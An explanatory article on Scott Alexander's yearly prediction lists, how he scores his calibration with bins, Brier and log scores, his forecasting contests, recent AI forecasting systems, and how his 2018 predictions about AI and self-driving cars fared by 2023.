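# Scott Alexander's yearly prediction gradings and his AI forecasts

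## How a year's predictions are written, resolved and scored

Scott Alexander is an American doctor and blogger who wrote Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. For every year from 2014 to 2021, he published a list of predictions with a probability for each, then publicly scored the list after the year ended. The predictions cover subjects ranging from elections and share prices to his own weight. In February 2018 he also wrote a separate list for 2023, which included forecasts about AI. He graded that list only once, so most of the evidence on how often his 80% predictions come true is from the yearly lists.

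The yearly lists test Alexander's calibration, the match between his stated probabilities and the outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. An overconfident forecaster is right less often than his probabilities imply, and an underconfident one more often. Alexander introduced his 2021 list in *Mantic Monday*, his forecasting column, and said he was not an expert on the topics. He wanted to know how well he could judge his own knowledge.

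Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose rain falls on three of the next ten days. Ann says "30%" every morning. Ben says "100%" on the three wet days and "0%" on the seven dry ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts distinguish the wet days from the dry ones. Carol says "90%" on the wet days and "10%" on the dry ones. She is less well calibrated than Ann, because she is right every time but claims only 90% confidence. Her forecasts are still far more useful than Ann's.

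### From the list to the graph

A year's list has about a hundred items (exactly 100 for 2020, 108 for 2021). Each is a statement that will turn out true or false, with a probability attached. Nearly all the probabilities are multiples of 10%, and a few are 5% or 95%. Alexander tries not to research the items or check their prices on prediction markets, where people bet on such events, though he sometimes already knows the price.

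Every list has a closing date. Under the 2019 rules, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) carried that January, the items concern what will be true on January 1, 2020, and the polls listed on Real Clear Politics that day settle any item about polling. The starting date varies more. Alexander wrote the 2020 and 2021 lists in April, so most of those forecasts cover about eight months, and he already knew that a pandemic had begun when he wrote the 2020 list.

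After the closing date, Alexander rules on each item himself. The *Mantic Monday* column of February 2021 gives his reasons for the first twenty rulings on the 2020 list, all related to COVID, and some of them were close. He ruled that the Bay Area lockdown had lasted until Election Day, even though it had loosened and then tightened again. He noted that other people might object, but "it's my question, I get to decide how it resolves." He leaned towards ruling that New York was not "widely considered" the worst-hit American city, but changed his mind after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz polled people and they said it was. He had given that prediction a 90% chance, and ruling it false would have lowered his result for the year's 90% predictions from 16 right out of 19 (84%) to 15 (79%).

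Readers can dispute rulings like these because they can see the statements, but they can't check the redacted items, which concern his private life or other people's. On the 2020 list, 24 of the 100 items hide a name, a title or the entire statement. He lifts some redactions later. In *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, for example, three hidden items that he had given a 20% chance turned out to be about where MIRI, an AI safety institute, might move. For the rest, readers have to take his word for the result. He has little reason to cheat at a test of himself, but readers can't offer evidence, such as a poll, when the outcome of a private item is doubtful.

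Alexander throws out some items because the statement proved confusing or depended on a condition that was never met. In 2020 he threw out eight of the 95 items with probabilities from 10% to 90%.

Alexander next flips every prediction below 50% into its opposite, so "10% yes" becomes "90% no". For example, he had given a 10% chance that the lockdown would last until Election Day. This became a 90% prediction that it would end sooner, and the flipped prediction was wrong. He then sorts the predictions into bins, one for each stated probability, and counts how many in each bin were right. Flipping gives him fewer bins, with more predictions in each. The 80% bin for 2020 combined eleven predictions at 80% and thirteen at 20%.

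A bin can also look good for reasons that have little to do with skill. On the 2019 list, Alexander gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke each a 20% chance of leading the Democratic field. At most one of them could lead, so after flipping, these four items were certain to add at least three right answers to the 80% bin, however poorly he had judged the candidates.

The last step is to graph the results, with the stated probability along the bottom and the share of predictions Alexander got right up the side. Econlib (2017) reprinted the 2016 graph, in which a red line marks perfect calibration and a blue line marks his results. Where the blue line is below the red line, he was overconfident.

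### The 2020 list, worked through

In his 2020 list, Alexander gave a 70% chance that he would post the list's scores before February 1, 2021. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) carried them on April 7. The counts below come from that post, *2020 Predictions*. The last column is the number of items multiplied by the stated probability.

| Bin | Items scored | Right | Share right | Right if perfectly calibrated |
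|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 2 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 16 | 8 | 50% | 9.6 |
| 70% | 21 | 15 | 71% | 14.7 |
| 80% | 22 | 14 | 64% | 17.6 |
| 90% | 19 | 16 | 84% | 17.1 |
| All | 87 | 55 | 63% | 63.5 |

In the post, Alexander doesn't say how many of the five predictions at 95% or 5% he got right, only that he did badly on them and that there were too few to mean much.

With perfect calibration, Alexander would be expected to get 63.5 of the 87 predictions right, or 73%. He got 55 right, or 63%, which makes him overconfident by about 10 points. Most of the shortfall of 8.5 came from his 80% predictions (3.6 short) and his 50% predictions (2.5 short). His 70% predictions came true almost exactly as often as expected.

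Could a well-calibrated forecaster have had a year like this through bad luck? Take the 80% bin. If each of the 22 items really had an 80% chance of being right, and the items were independent, the chance of 14 or fewer right is

$$P(X \le 14) = \sum_{k=0}^{14} \binom{22}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{22-k} \approx 0.056$$

or about one in eighteen. That is suggestive, but I-told-you-so territory it isn't: with five bins to choose from, one of them will often look odd. The items weren't independent either. Alexander traced most of his misses to two big misjudgements, and when errors come in clumps, bad bins turn up more often than the formula implies.

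Pooling the bins avoids the problem of picking the worst one. For all 87 items, the standard deviation of the number right is about 4, so a shortfall of 8.5 is a little over two standard deviations. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 2% of the time. Without the 50% bin, the count is 53 right against an expected 59, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time. So how bad the 2020 results look depends a fair amount on whether the 50% bin should count.

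### The quarrel over 50% predictions

Alexander's readers argue every year about whether 50% predictions mean anything, and he encourages them. With the 2019 list, he invited them to have "a big fight" about it. When he graded that list, in a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) carried in April 2020, he conceded that 50% predictions don't mean anything, but said he makes them anyway because he is 50-50 on some things. A year later he again told readers to continue the debate.

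The objection to the 50% bin is that its results depend on how the forecaster words each prediction. "Fewer than 300,000 US coronavirus deaths: 50%" expresses the same belief as "300,000 or more: 50%", but the toll was about 353,000, so the first counts as wrong and the second would have counted as right. No other bin has this problem, because an 80% prediction reworded as its opposite becomes a 20% prediction, which is flipped back into the 80% bin with the same result. At 50%, there is no rule for which version to score.

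In 2020, Alexander got 2 of his nine 50% predictions right, or 22%. If he had reversed all nine statements, he would have got 7 right, or 78%, and by reversing only some of them he could have had any score from zero to nine. His beliefs and the events of 2020 would have been the same in every case. The 22% is therefore worthless as a measure of calibration, and the year's shortfall should not include the 2.5 items it adds.

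The defenders reply that Alexander didn't choose his wording at random. He wrote "Trump is re-elected" and "a coronavirus vaccine has been approved", and if the statements that come naturally to him keep turning out false, he has learned something about himself. This argument is stronger than it first looks, because flipping can hide such a bias in the other bins. If a forecaster thinks everything is likelier to happen than it really is, his 80% items come true less than 80% of the time, and his 20% items less than 20% of the time. Flipping the 20% items turns them into 80% predictions that are right more than 80% of the time, so the two errors at least partly cancel in the merged bin. The bias can still show in the 50% bin, the only one that keeps every statement in the direction he wrote it.

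The 2-of-9 result doesn't reveal such a habit, because chance could explain it. Nine tosses of a fair coin split 7–2 or worse, in either direction, about 18% of the time. In 2021 Alexander got 7 of 13 right at 50%. The two years together make 9 of 22, and 22 tosses of a fair coin land at least that far from even about half the time.

A better test is to add up the probabilities without flipping any of them. The probabilities Alexander gave to "yes" on the twenty COVID items total 9.9, and by his own rulings ten of the statements came true. A lean towards expecting things to happen therefore doesn't explain what went wrong with those forecasts.

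A forecaster can make the 50% bin informative by setting a wording rule in advance, such as always stating the outcome that most people would think less likely. If half of those statements came true, he would have beaten common opinion. Alexander has never announced such a rule, and for many of his predictions, such as whether he will eat at one restaurant more than any other, it is hard to say what most people would expect.

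### Two scores that also measure knowledge

Ann's "30%" every morning would put her on the line of perfect calibration. Showing that Ben knows more than she does requires a score calculated for each forecast separately, usually the Brier score or the logarithmic score.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

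$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Alexander gave the long lockdown a 10% chance and it happened, so he scores $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ on that item. A prediction of 40% would have scored 0.36. A prediction of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the rain example, Ben scores 0, Carol 0.01 and Ann 0.21. These scores rank the three forecasters by usefulness, which a calibration graph does not do.

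The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = \ln p(\text{what happened})$$

With the logarithmic score, higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The lockdown item scores $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$. It would have scored $-4.61$ at 1% and minus infinity at 0%. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1 per item, so the two scores differ most when a forecaster was nearly certain and wrong.

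Both scores are hard to game because a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability he really believes. For the Brier score, suppose he thinks an event has probability $q$ and states $p$. His expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. A calibration graph can be gamed, since a forecaster could assign 70% to seven events he is sure will happen and three he is sure won't, and his 70% point would fall exactly on the line of perfect calibration.

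Flipping a prediction doesn't change its squared error, so the bin counts are enough to calculate a Brier score for the 87 items of 2020, which is 0.218. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities would expect about 0.181, and one who said 50% to everything would get 0.25. Because Alexander was overconfident, he beat the 50% forecaster by only about half as much as his probabilities implied.

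On the twenty COVID items, Alexander's advantage over 50-50 guessing disappeared. He scored them himself in February 2021 with a logarithmic rule, shifted so that a 50-50 guess earns zero, and got a negative total. Recomputing from his original probabilities and rulings gives about −0.5, on a scale where a perfect set of answers earns about 14. Two misses, one on the lockdown and the other on his 90% prediction that he would be back to working outside his home, together lowered his score by 3.2 points. His Brier score on the same items is 0.2485, slightly better than the 0.25 for 50-50 guesses. Whether he did better than 50-50 guessing depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes, and twenty questions are too few to settle it.

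Neither score means much unless someone else has answered the same questions, because anybody can score well on a list of easy ones. Two other people answered Alexander's questions: Mowshowitz, a former professional trader who saw Alexander's numbers first, scored better than Alexander, and Bucky, a LessWrong user who hadn't seen them, scored worse. Alexander reports in *Mantic Monday* that he did best of the three on the purely biological questions and worst on events in his own life, such as whether he would catch COVID. He attributed the second result to chance, since in earlier years he had done no worse on personal questions than on scientific ones.

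## What the results from 2014 to 2021 show

Alexander was overconfident in 2020, but he leaned slightly towards underconfidence in the other years for which he gave a verdict. The table shows how many predictions he got right out of the number scored in each bin for 2016, 2020 and 2021. His verdicts on 2014, 2015 and 2019 come from remarks in later posts.

| Year | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% and 99% | His verdict |
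|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | | | | | | Much like 2016 |
| 2015 | | | | | | | Much like 2016 |
| 2016 | 8/13 | 12/21 | 13/16 | 13/16 | 16/17 | 12/12 | Some underconfidence at 70% |
| 2017 | | | | | | | |
| 2018 | | | | | | | |
| 2019 | | | | | | | 4% underconfident |
| 2020 | 2/9 | 8/16 | 15/21 | 14/22 | 16/19 | | About 10% overconfident |
| 2021 | 7/13 | 11/22 | 20/26 | 20/23 | 10/11 | 8/8 | Very slightly underconfident, except at 60% |
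| Total | 17/35 | 31/59 | 48/63 | 47/61 | 42/47 | 20/20 | |

The 2016 figures are from *Prediction Calibration* (2017), a blog post on scoring methods that quotes Alexander's results. Alexander thought that year's deviation at 70% was probably meaningless by itself. But 2014 and 2015 had looked similar, so he concluded that he was probably a little underconfident at medium probabilities.

In *2020 Predictions* he concluded from that year's results that he overestimates how long his friends' relationships will last, though not his own, and that he is bad at predicting what he will buy. A year later he saw no consistent pattern in his errors and didn't plan to change much. He was pleased with the 2021 result because he thought the questions had been harder than usual.

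### Normal years and strange years

Most of Alexander's 2020 misses came from expecting lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and from not foreseeing his trouble with the New York Times. In June 2020 he took Slate Star Codex offline because a Times reporter planned to publish his real name. He later left his job and restarted the blog under its present name. In April 2020 he had given himself only a 5% chance of having definite plans to quit work or start a business.

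At first he refused to treat this as an excuse, since a calibrated forecaster should allow for shocks, but then he wondered whether it was one. Suppose one year in five is strange, nobody can tell in advance which, and in strange years his 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time. For those predictions to come true 80% of the time overall, they must come true 85% of the time in normal years, because 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore look underconfident in most years and badly overconfident in a few.

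Alexander asked readers to remind him to check whether his overconfidence and underconfidence average out over the years. On his measure, which includes the disputed 50% bin, he was underconfident by about 4 points in 2016, 4 in 2019 and 2 in 2021, and overconfident by about 10 in 2020. Those four figures average to zero.

The result is nearly the same without the 50% bin. Over the three years with full counts, he got 168 of 230 predictions right in the 60% to 90% bins, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to get 170.6. The standard deviation is about 6.4, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the bins above 90% are included, he is only about one standard deviation below the expected total, even if all five of the uncounted 2020 predictions at 95% or 5% were wrong.

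Over these years, Alexander's overconfidence in the strange year and his underconfidence in the normal ones average out. But these years include only one strange year, and the balance depends on how common such years are. If he is overconfident by ten points in a strange year and underconfident by about three in a normal one, the errors cancel when roughly one year in four is strange. If it is more like one in eight, he is slightly underconfident overall.

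The excuse also works better for Alexander's error about the Times, which he had no warning of, than for his error about the pandemic. It applies when a forecaster can't tell what kind of year he is in, but Alexander wrote the 2020 list in April, during a lockdown, so he had good reason to be less sure of himself on the pandemic questions.

### What the bins can and can't tell

The most common complaint about this scoring method is that the bins contain too few predictions. In 2021, one more miss would have lowered the accuracy of Alexander's 90% bin from 91% to 82%. *Prediction Calibration* adds that a graph gives a bin of three predictions the same visual weight as a bin of thirty, and that sorting predictions into bins encourages forecasters to use round numbers.

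The post offers an alternative that uses every prediction at once. If a forecaster is calibrated at 70%, each correct answer implies that he made about 1/0.7 = 1.4 predictions at that level, and each miss implies about 1/0.3 = 3.3. Adding these up separately over the right and wrong answers gives two estimates of how many predictions he made:

$$S = \sum_{\text{right}} \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad F = \sum_{\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

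For a calibrated forecaster, both $F$ and $S$ should be close to the actual number of predictions. An overconfident forecaster has too many misses, which makes $F$ larger than $S$. Applied to Alexander's 60% to 90% predictions, the method gives 70 and 110 for 2020, when he made 78. For the three years together, it gives 226 and 240, and the actual total was 230. This agrees with the simple pooled count.

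Pooling also makes the individual bins more informative. His 60% predictions came true 53% of the time, and the rate was below 60% in all three years. With 59 predictions, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 15% of the time, so this may be bad luck. His 70% and 80% predictions came true 76% and 77% of the time, so there isn't much sign that he can tell the two levels apart.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem, because adding more predictions from the same year doesn't remove them. If any two of the $n$ predictions in a year have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number right grows by a factor of about

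$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

For the 87 items of 2020, a correlation of only 0.02 makes this factor 2.7 and raises the standard deviation from about 4 to 6.6. Alexander's shortfall of 8.5 is then 1.3 standard deviations instead of two, which is unremarkable. The same correction makes his good years weaker evidence too. For judging how he copes with shocks, eight lists are closer to eight observations than to several hundred. More years of predictions would help, but he had begun to lose interest in the yearly lists well before the pandemic. In a February 2018 post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), he wrote that they were nearing the limit of their usefulness, since "not much changes from year to year".

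### Rulings by the forecaster himself

Two of Alexander's rulings on the 2021 list drew objections. In one, he ruled that Google had widely allowed remote work, "no questions asked", an outcome he had given a 20% chance. A Google manager objected that the policy lasted only as long as the pandemic, and that staff who wanted to stay remote had to apply. Mowshowitz reviewed the whole list in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* (2022). He first accepted the Google ruling, then read more of the comments and decided the item should count neither way.

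The other dispute was over a 40% prediction that a new variant would appear that no existing vaccine was more than 50% effective against. Alexander conceded that the wording was ambiguous because he hadn't said whether he meant protection against infection or death. He settled on infection and ruled the prediction true because of Omicron. Mowshowitz would have excluded it because a booster brought protection back above 50%.

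In both cases Alexander ruled against himself. Reversing the Google ruling would give him 21 right out of 23 at 80% instead of 20, and reversing the vaccine ruling would give him 12 out of 22 at 60% instead of 11. He ruled in his own favor on a close call about New York in 2020, but the disputed rulings are too few to change his overall results much.

### Easy questions and missing comparisons

Mowshowitz's main objection is that calibration is only "a small part of making good predictions". Because Alexander can choose easy questions, Mowshowitz prefers to examine the reasoning behind each prediction, and he wishes Alexander would publish more of it. A reader at Econlib had a similar worry about the 2016 results and wondered whether Alexander was "sandbagging", or deliberately stating less confidence than he felt.

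About a third of Alexander's scored predictions for 2021 were at 50% or 60%, though, so his lists are not padded with near-certainties. Writing your own questions also doesn't guarantee good calibration. The journalist Matthew Yglesias did far worse than Alexander with his own predictions for 2021. In *Predictions are hard*, he found that only 50% of his 90% predictions and 29% of his 70% predictions had come true.

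The yearly posts don't include base rates (how often events of a given kind happen), which would help to show how much Alexander knows. Base rates are easy to estimate for three items on the 2021 list. Alexander gave a 20% chance of a flare-up in Ukraine significantly worse than anything in the past five years, 5% for one between Israel and the Palestinians worse than anything in ten, and 5% for one between China and Taiwan worse than anything in fifty. Someone who knew nothing about these conflicts could assume that each year is equally likely to be the worst. That gives one chance in six, one in eleven and one in fifty-one, or 17%, 9% and 2%, and Alexander's numbers are not obviously better than these.

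A cruder benchmark covers all 230 pooled predictions. It keeps Alexander's view of which outcome is likelier but gives that outcome a 73% probability every time, because that is how often he was right. The benchmark's Brier score is 0.197, compared with 0.183 for Alexander's own probabilities and 0.25 for 50-50 guessing. Most of his advantage over guessing therefore came from picking the likelier side, and a smaller part from knowing when to be more or less sure. Even this comparison slightly overstates his skill, since picking the likelier side is trivial on an easy question.

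### The 2021 comparison with Mowshowitz and the markets

*Scott Alexander 2021 Predictions*, by the LessWrong user Simon M (2022), compares Alexander, Mowshowitz and prediction markets on 19 items from Alexander's 2021 list. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.20 for Alexander, 0.16 for Mowshowitz and 0.14 for the markets.

The post also gave logarithmic scores, but a commenter noticed that the formula was wrong and would have rewarded people for always claiming certainty. Using the correct formula doesn't change the order. The same forecasts average about −0.58 for Alexander, −0.49 for Mowshowitz and −0.43 for the markets, where higher is better and guessing 50% every time would score −0.69.

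The comparison was not fair, and it covered only nineteen questions. Mowshowitz saw Alexander's numbers before giving his own, as he had in 2020. He complained that Simon M had used an outdated version of his post, and that "buy to 60%" had meant a probability of at least 60%, not exactly 60%. One question also accounts for more than a third of the gap between Alexander and the markets. Alexander gave a 70% chance that the Dow Jones share index would end the year above 37,500, while the markets' figure was 20%, and the index did not end above that level.

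Alexander took the result calmly in *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, writing that nobody should be able to beat the market consistently. In an earlier exchange with Mowshowitz, he had explained that most people aren't trying to beat a market and can accept its price where one exists. He cares about calibration because he wants to forecast where there is no market, for example on whether he would be happier if he quit his job. Calibration is one of the few ways to check such forecasts.

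That is a good defence of calibration as a habit. It doesn't quite answer the objection, because a person deciding whether to quit a job also needs forecasts that help distinguish good options from bad ones.

### From a personal list to a contest

Alexander appears not to have graded a personal yearly list since his 2021 one. He turned to contests in which he and his readers answered the same questions, which removes the advantage of writing easy ones. For 2022, 508 people gave probabilities on 71 questions. For 2023, as he reported in *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), about 3,300 people answered 50. Entrants were supposed to spend no more than five minutes on each question.

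The table gives the share of entrants that each forecaster or method would have beaten. "Superforecasters" are people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and Metaculus is a forecasting site that gives more weight to users with good records.

| Forecaster or method | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 54% | 88% |
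| Median superforecaster | 84% | 70% |
| Average of all entrants | 84% | 95% |
| Average of superforecasters | 97% | between 95% and 98% |
| Prediction markets (Manifold in 2023) | 99.5% | 89% |
| Metaculus | | 99.5% |

Averaging did well in both years, and there is a mathematical reason for it. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $n$ people's probabilities and $o$ is the outcome, then

$$(\bar{p}-o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

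The Brier penalty for a crowd's average forecast equals the members' average penalty minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one person says 60%, another says 90%, and the event happens. Their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the penalty for their average forecast of 75% is only 0.0625. The average forecast never does worse than its members do on average, and it gains most when they disagree most. The contests used other scoring rules, but averaging never does worse under a logarithmic score either.

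The share of its members that the crowd beat varied from year to year, and the identity doesn't guarantee that it will be as high as 95%. The markets' results varied more. They beat nearly everyone in 2022, when traders could do as much research as they liked, but in 2023 Manifold did worse than the median guess of 150 randomly chosen entrants. That result puzzled Alexander enough that he asked someone to double-check it.

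Individual winners owed a lot to luck. Five of the fifteen best entrants from 2022 entered again, and on average they placed at the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and finish higher than that through luck. His own results (average in 2022, 88th percentile in 2023) suggest that he is a decent forecaster but not an exceptional one, and he has never claimed to be exceptional.

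### AI on the lists, and AI as the forecaster

The yearly lists hardly test Alexander's forecasts about AI. He wrote the 2020 list shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that made AI progress hard to ignore, and none of the list's visible items is about AI. The 2021 list has none about AI progress either, and its closest items are three about MIRI's possible move. A few redacted items might concern AI, but outsiders can't score them.

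Calibration on elections and share prices doesn't necessarily carry over to AI, and in 2026 Alexander gave a reason to doubt that it does. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes commercial systems that lead an ordinary language model through a long research process. He asked one, made by FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost him $8 and returned 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The similarity of these forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate, and nobody can score the question for years.

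In November he went further. AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions", Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialized ones. The evidence for "equal" is strong. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, a standard test, and held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. (He works with Preseen, though a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete.)

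It is less certain that bots "beat" human forecasters. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a difference to be significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Averaging had limits here too, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten.

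The exception is AI itself, which Alexander called "a forecasting anomaly" because the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

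## The 2018 predictions for 2023 and how they were graded

Alexander thought that too little changed in a year, and that most of what did change was hard to turn into an objective question. So for his blog's fifth anniversary in February 2018, he made predictions about the next five years. Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018) has 70 numbered predictions in 14 groups, and he planned to grade them all on February 15, 2023.

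Nearly every group of predictions opens with prose about a field, such as cryptocurrency or the European Union, and then gives numbered probabilities. Alexander could describe in the prose how people would talk and what would feel important, but he gave probabilities only for what he could reduce to a short statement. For AI, the two parts match poorly, and his most interesting claims are in the prose.

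Alexander went as low as 1% on a few predictions, but he still rounded his probabilities to fixed levels. When a reader said he would happily bet on Trump's re-election at 4 to 1, Alexander explained in the comments how he had reached 20%. He saw three things that might stop Trump from running, each with a 10–15% chance, which left about a 66% chance that Trump would run. He gave Trump a 35–40% chance of winning if he ran. That comes to about 25%, which Alexander rounded down to 20% "given the bins".

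### The seven AI items

The outcomes in this table are based on the predictions' wording and on events up to February 2023. They are not Alexander's own rulings.

| | Item | Alexander's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-driving cars that ordinary people can hail operate in one or more US cities | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No |
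| 3 | Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No |
| 4 | Self-driving cars are on sale to ordinary people for under $100,000 | 30% | No |
| 5 | AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | Yes, but disputed |
| 6 | MIRI still exists | 80% | Yes |
| 7 | AI risk as a field feels more / equally / less widely accepted | 50% / 40% / 10% | Probably more |

Alexander published his grades that February in *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023*, together with his predictions for 2028. In 2018 he had given himself a 90% chance of remembering to grade the list, and that prediction came true.

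Items 2, 3 and 6 are easy to resolve. Phoenix was the only top-ten city that clearly had driverless taxis for the public (San Francisco had them too, but it isn't one of the ten largest cities). No company was running driverless trucks on a scale close to that of item 3, and MIRI was still operating. The other four items need some judgement.

Whether item 1 came true depends on what counts as a self-driving car. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) described riding in driverless Cruise taxis in San Francisco in 2022. Brooks is a useful source because he is hard to impress. He published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars six weeks before Alexander's list and has promised to review them every January for 32 years. In a later scorecard, he took the stricter view that a taxi relying on help from remote staff isn't a self-driving car.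 By that standard, item 1 failed. But Alexander wrote about what an average person could hail, and a passenger behind an empty driver's seat would probably say the car was driving itself.

Item 4 is closer than it looks, but "no" is the better ruling. At the start of 2023, Tesla was selling software called Full Self-Driving for $15,000, and a buyer could get both the software and a car to run it for well under $100,000. Going by the product's name, the item came true. As Brooks pointed out, though, the software didn't give the driver full confidence, and Tesla required drivers to stay ready to take over. A car that needs a licensed driver watching the road is not self-driving in the sense that the Cruise taxis were.

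Item 5 depends on who counts as "a top human player" of StarCraft, a strategy video game. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar program had beaten two professionals, and later that year it ranked above 99.8% of players. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still held that AI had not won at StarCraft. AlphaStar never beat the absolute champions, and the commenter had seen no progress since 2019.

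That objection isn't decisive, as it would be if Alexander had written "the best human player", because he wrote "a top human player". A full-time professional fits that description, much as a chess grandmaster would. The 99.8% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most ranked players are amateurs. Alexander also thought of AlphaStar as a success before he graded the list. *DeepMind*, a page in an online index to his posts, quotes his 2022 remark "in their defense, it won", which was about the program's training cost of more than $1 million.

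Only Alexander can grade item 7, because it is about how accepted the field "subjectively feels". The *DeepMind* page also quotes a remark of his that suggests the answer is "more". He wrote that AI safety had started as a hobbyhorse of a few transhumanists and had become "a medium-sized respectable field". But he was comparing it with the early 2000s, and part of that growth had happened by 2018.

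### Claims in the prose

Alexander's main prediction about AI was that its achievements would be spectacular but nobody would be willing to say they signified anything broader. AI would win at increasingly complicated games, and people would call it a parlor trick. If translation became outstanding (he first wrote "flawless", then crossed it out), people would say that language is just a formal system that a computer can brute-force without understanding. If AI could generate images and even stories from a prompt, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art. He predicted that nothing before 2023 would change this way of thinking.

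Taken literally, this was wrong, and Alexander is one of the counterexamples. In 2021 he argued that game-playing programs and language models had shown that one basic method generalizes very well, and he wrote that "the path from here to AGI is pretty straight". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) Forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds too. *GPT-4*, another page in the index, quotes a post from early 2023 in which he noted that in one year they had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which he thought was something of an overreaction.

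The forecast holds up better as a description of the typical reaction, but it could hardly have failed. The claims about translation and art begin with "if", so they would not have been wrong even if AI had made no progress. The claim that "we will hear" that language is just a formal system requires only that somebody says so, which somebody online was almost certain to do. Alexander could have made the claim testable by naming the share of people or newspaper columns that would react this way.

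Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, suggested a sharper version within days of Alexander's post and later reprinted it there in *5 Year Predictions* (2023). His version at least separates two ways of dismissing AI. He expected that however good AI translation became, doubters would point to the AI's dumb mistakes, and only a tiny fraction of them would argue about whether translation is a good test of understanding.

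A dispute from 2022 fits what both McCluskey and Alexander had expected. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, offered to bet Alexander that he and a colleague could find lots of failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. McCluskey had expected this kind of argument from dumb mistakes. Alexander himself wrote in the same dispute that an AI able to switch between poetry and chess "still seems like a clever parlor trick", a reaction he had predicted in 2018.

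Alexander predicted that there would be no "Truckpocalypse" before 2023 and no obvious sign of large-scale technological unemployment. He was right. US unemployment was 3.4% in January 2023, the lowest since 1969, and the pandemic caused the one big spike in the intervening years. The prediction could have failed, since a collapse in trucking jobs would have been obvious to everybody. Milder evidence would have been less likely to change his mind, because he had explained it away in advance. He wrote that everyone would tell him he was wrong, but that he would be right and they would be misreading other changes, such as outsourcing or new disability policies.

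McCluskey's predictions were again easier to check. He gave a 70% chance of a recession that pushed unemployment above 6%, with about half of the commentators blaming technology, and an 80% chance that he would come to believe technological unemployment was accelerating. A recession came in 2020 and unemployment went far above 6%, but in 2023 he concluded that he had been "very wrong about the causes".

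Alexander also wrote that AI safety would occupy about the same share of the public imagination as in 2018. He gave no way of measuring this, and the answer depends heavily on the date. February 15, 2023 was eleven weeks after ChatGPT was released and a month before GPT-4 was.

### The comparison with McCluskey

McCluskey also gave probabilities for the seven AI items. Six of them have yes-or-no answers, so the forecasts can be compared on those six using the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps in this table.

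| Item | Outcome | Alexander | Squared gap | McCluskey | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hail a self-driving car in one city | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2. In five of the ten largest | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3. 5% of truck drivers replaced | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4. Buy one for under $100,000 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 5. StarCraft | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.09 |
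| 6. MIRI still exists | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.36 | | 1.02 |

Dividing by six gives

$$\text{Alexander: } \frac{0.36}{6} = 0.06 \qquad \text{McCluskey: } \frac{1.02}{6} = 0.17$$

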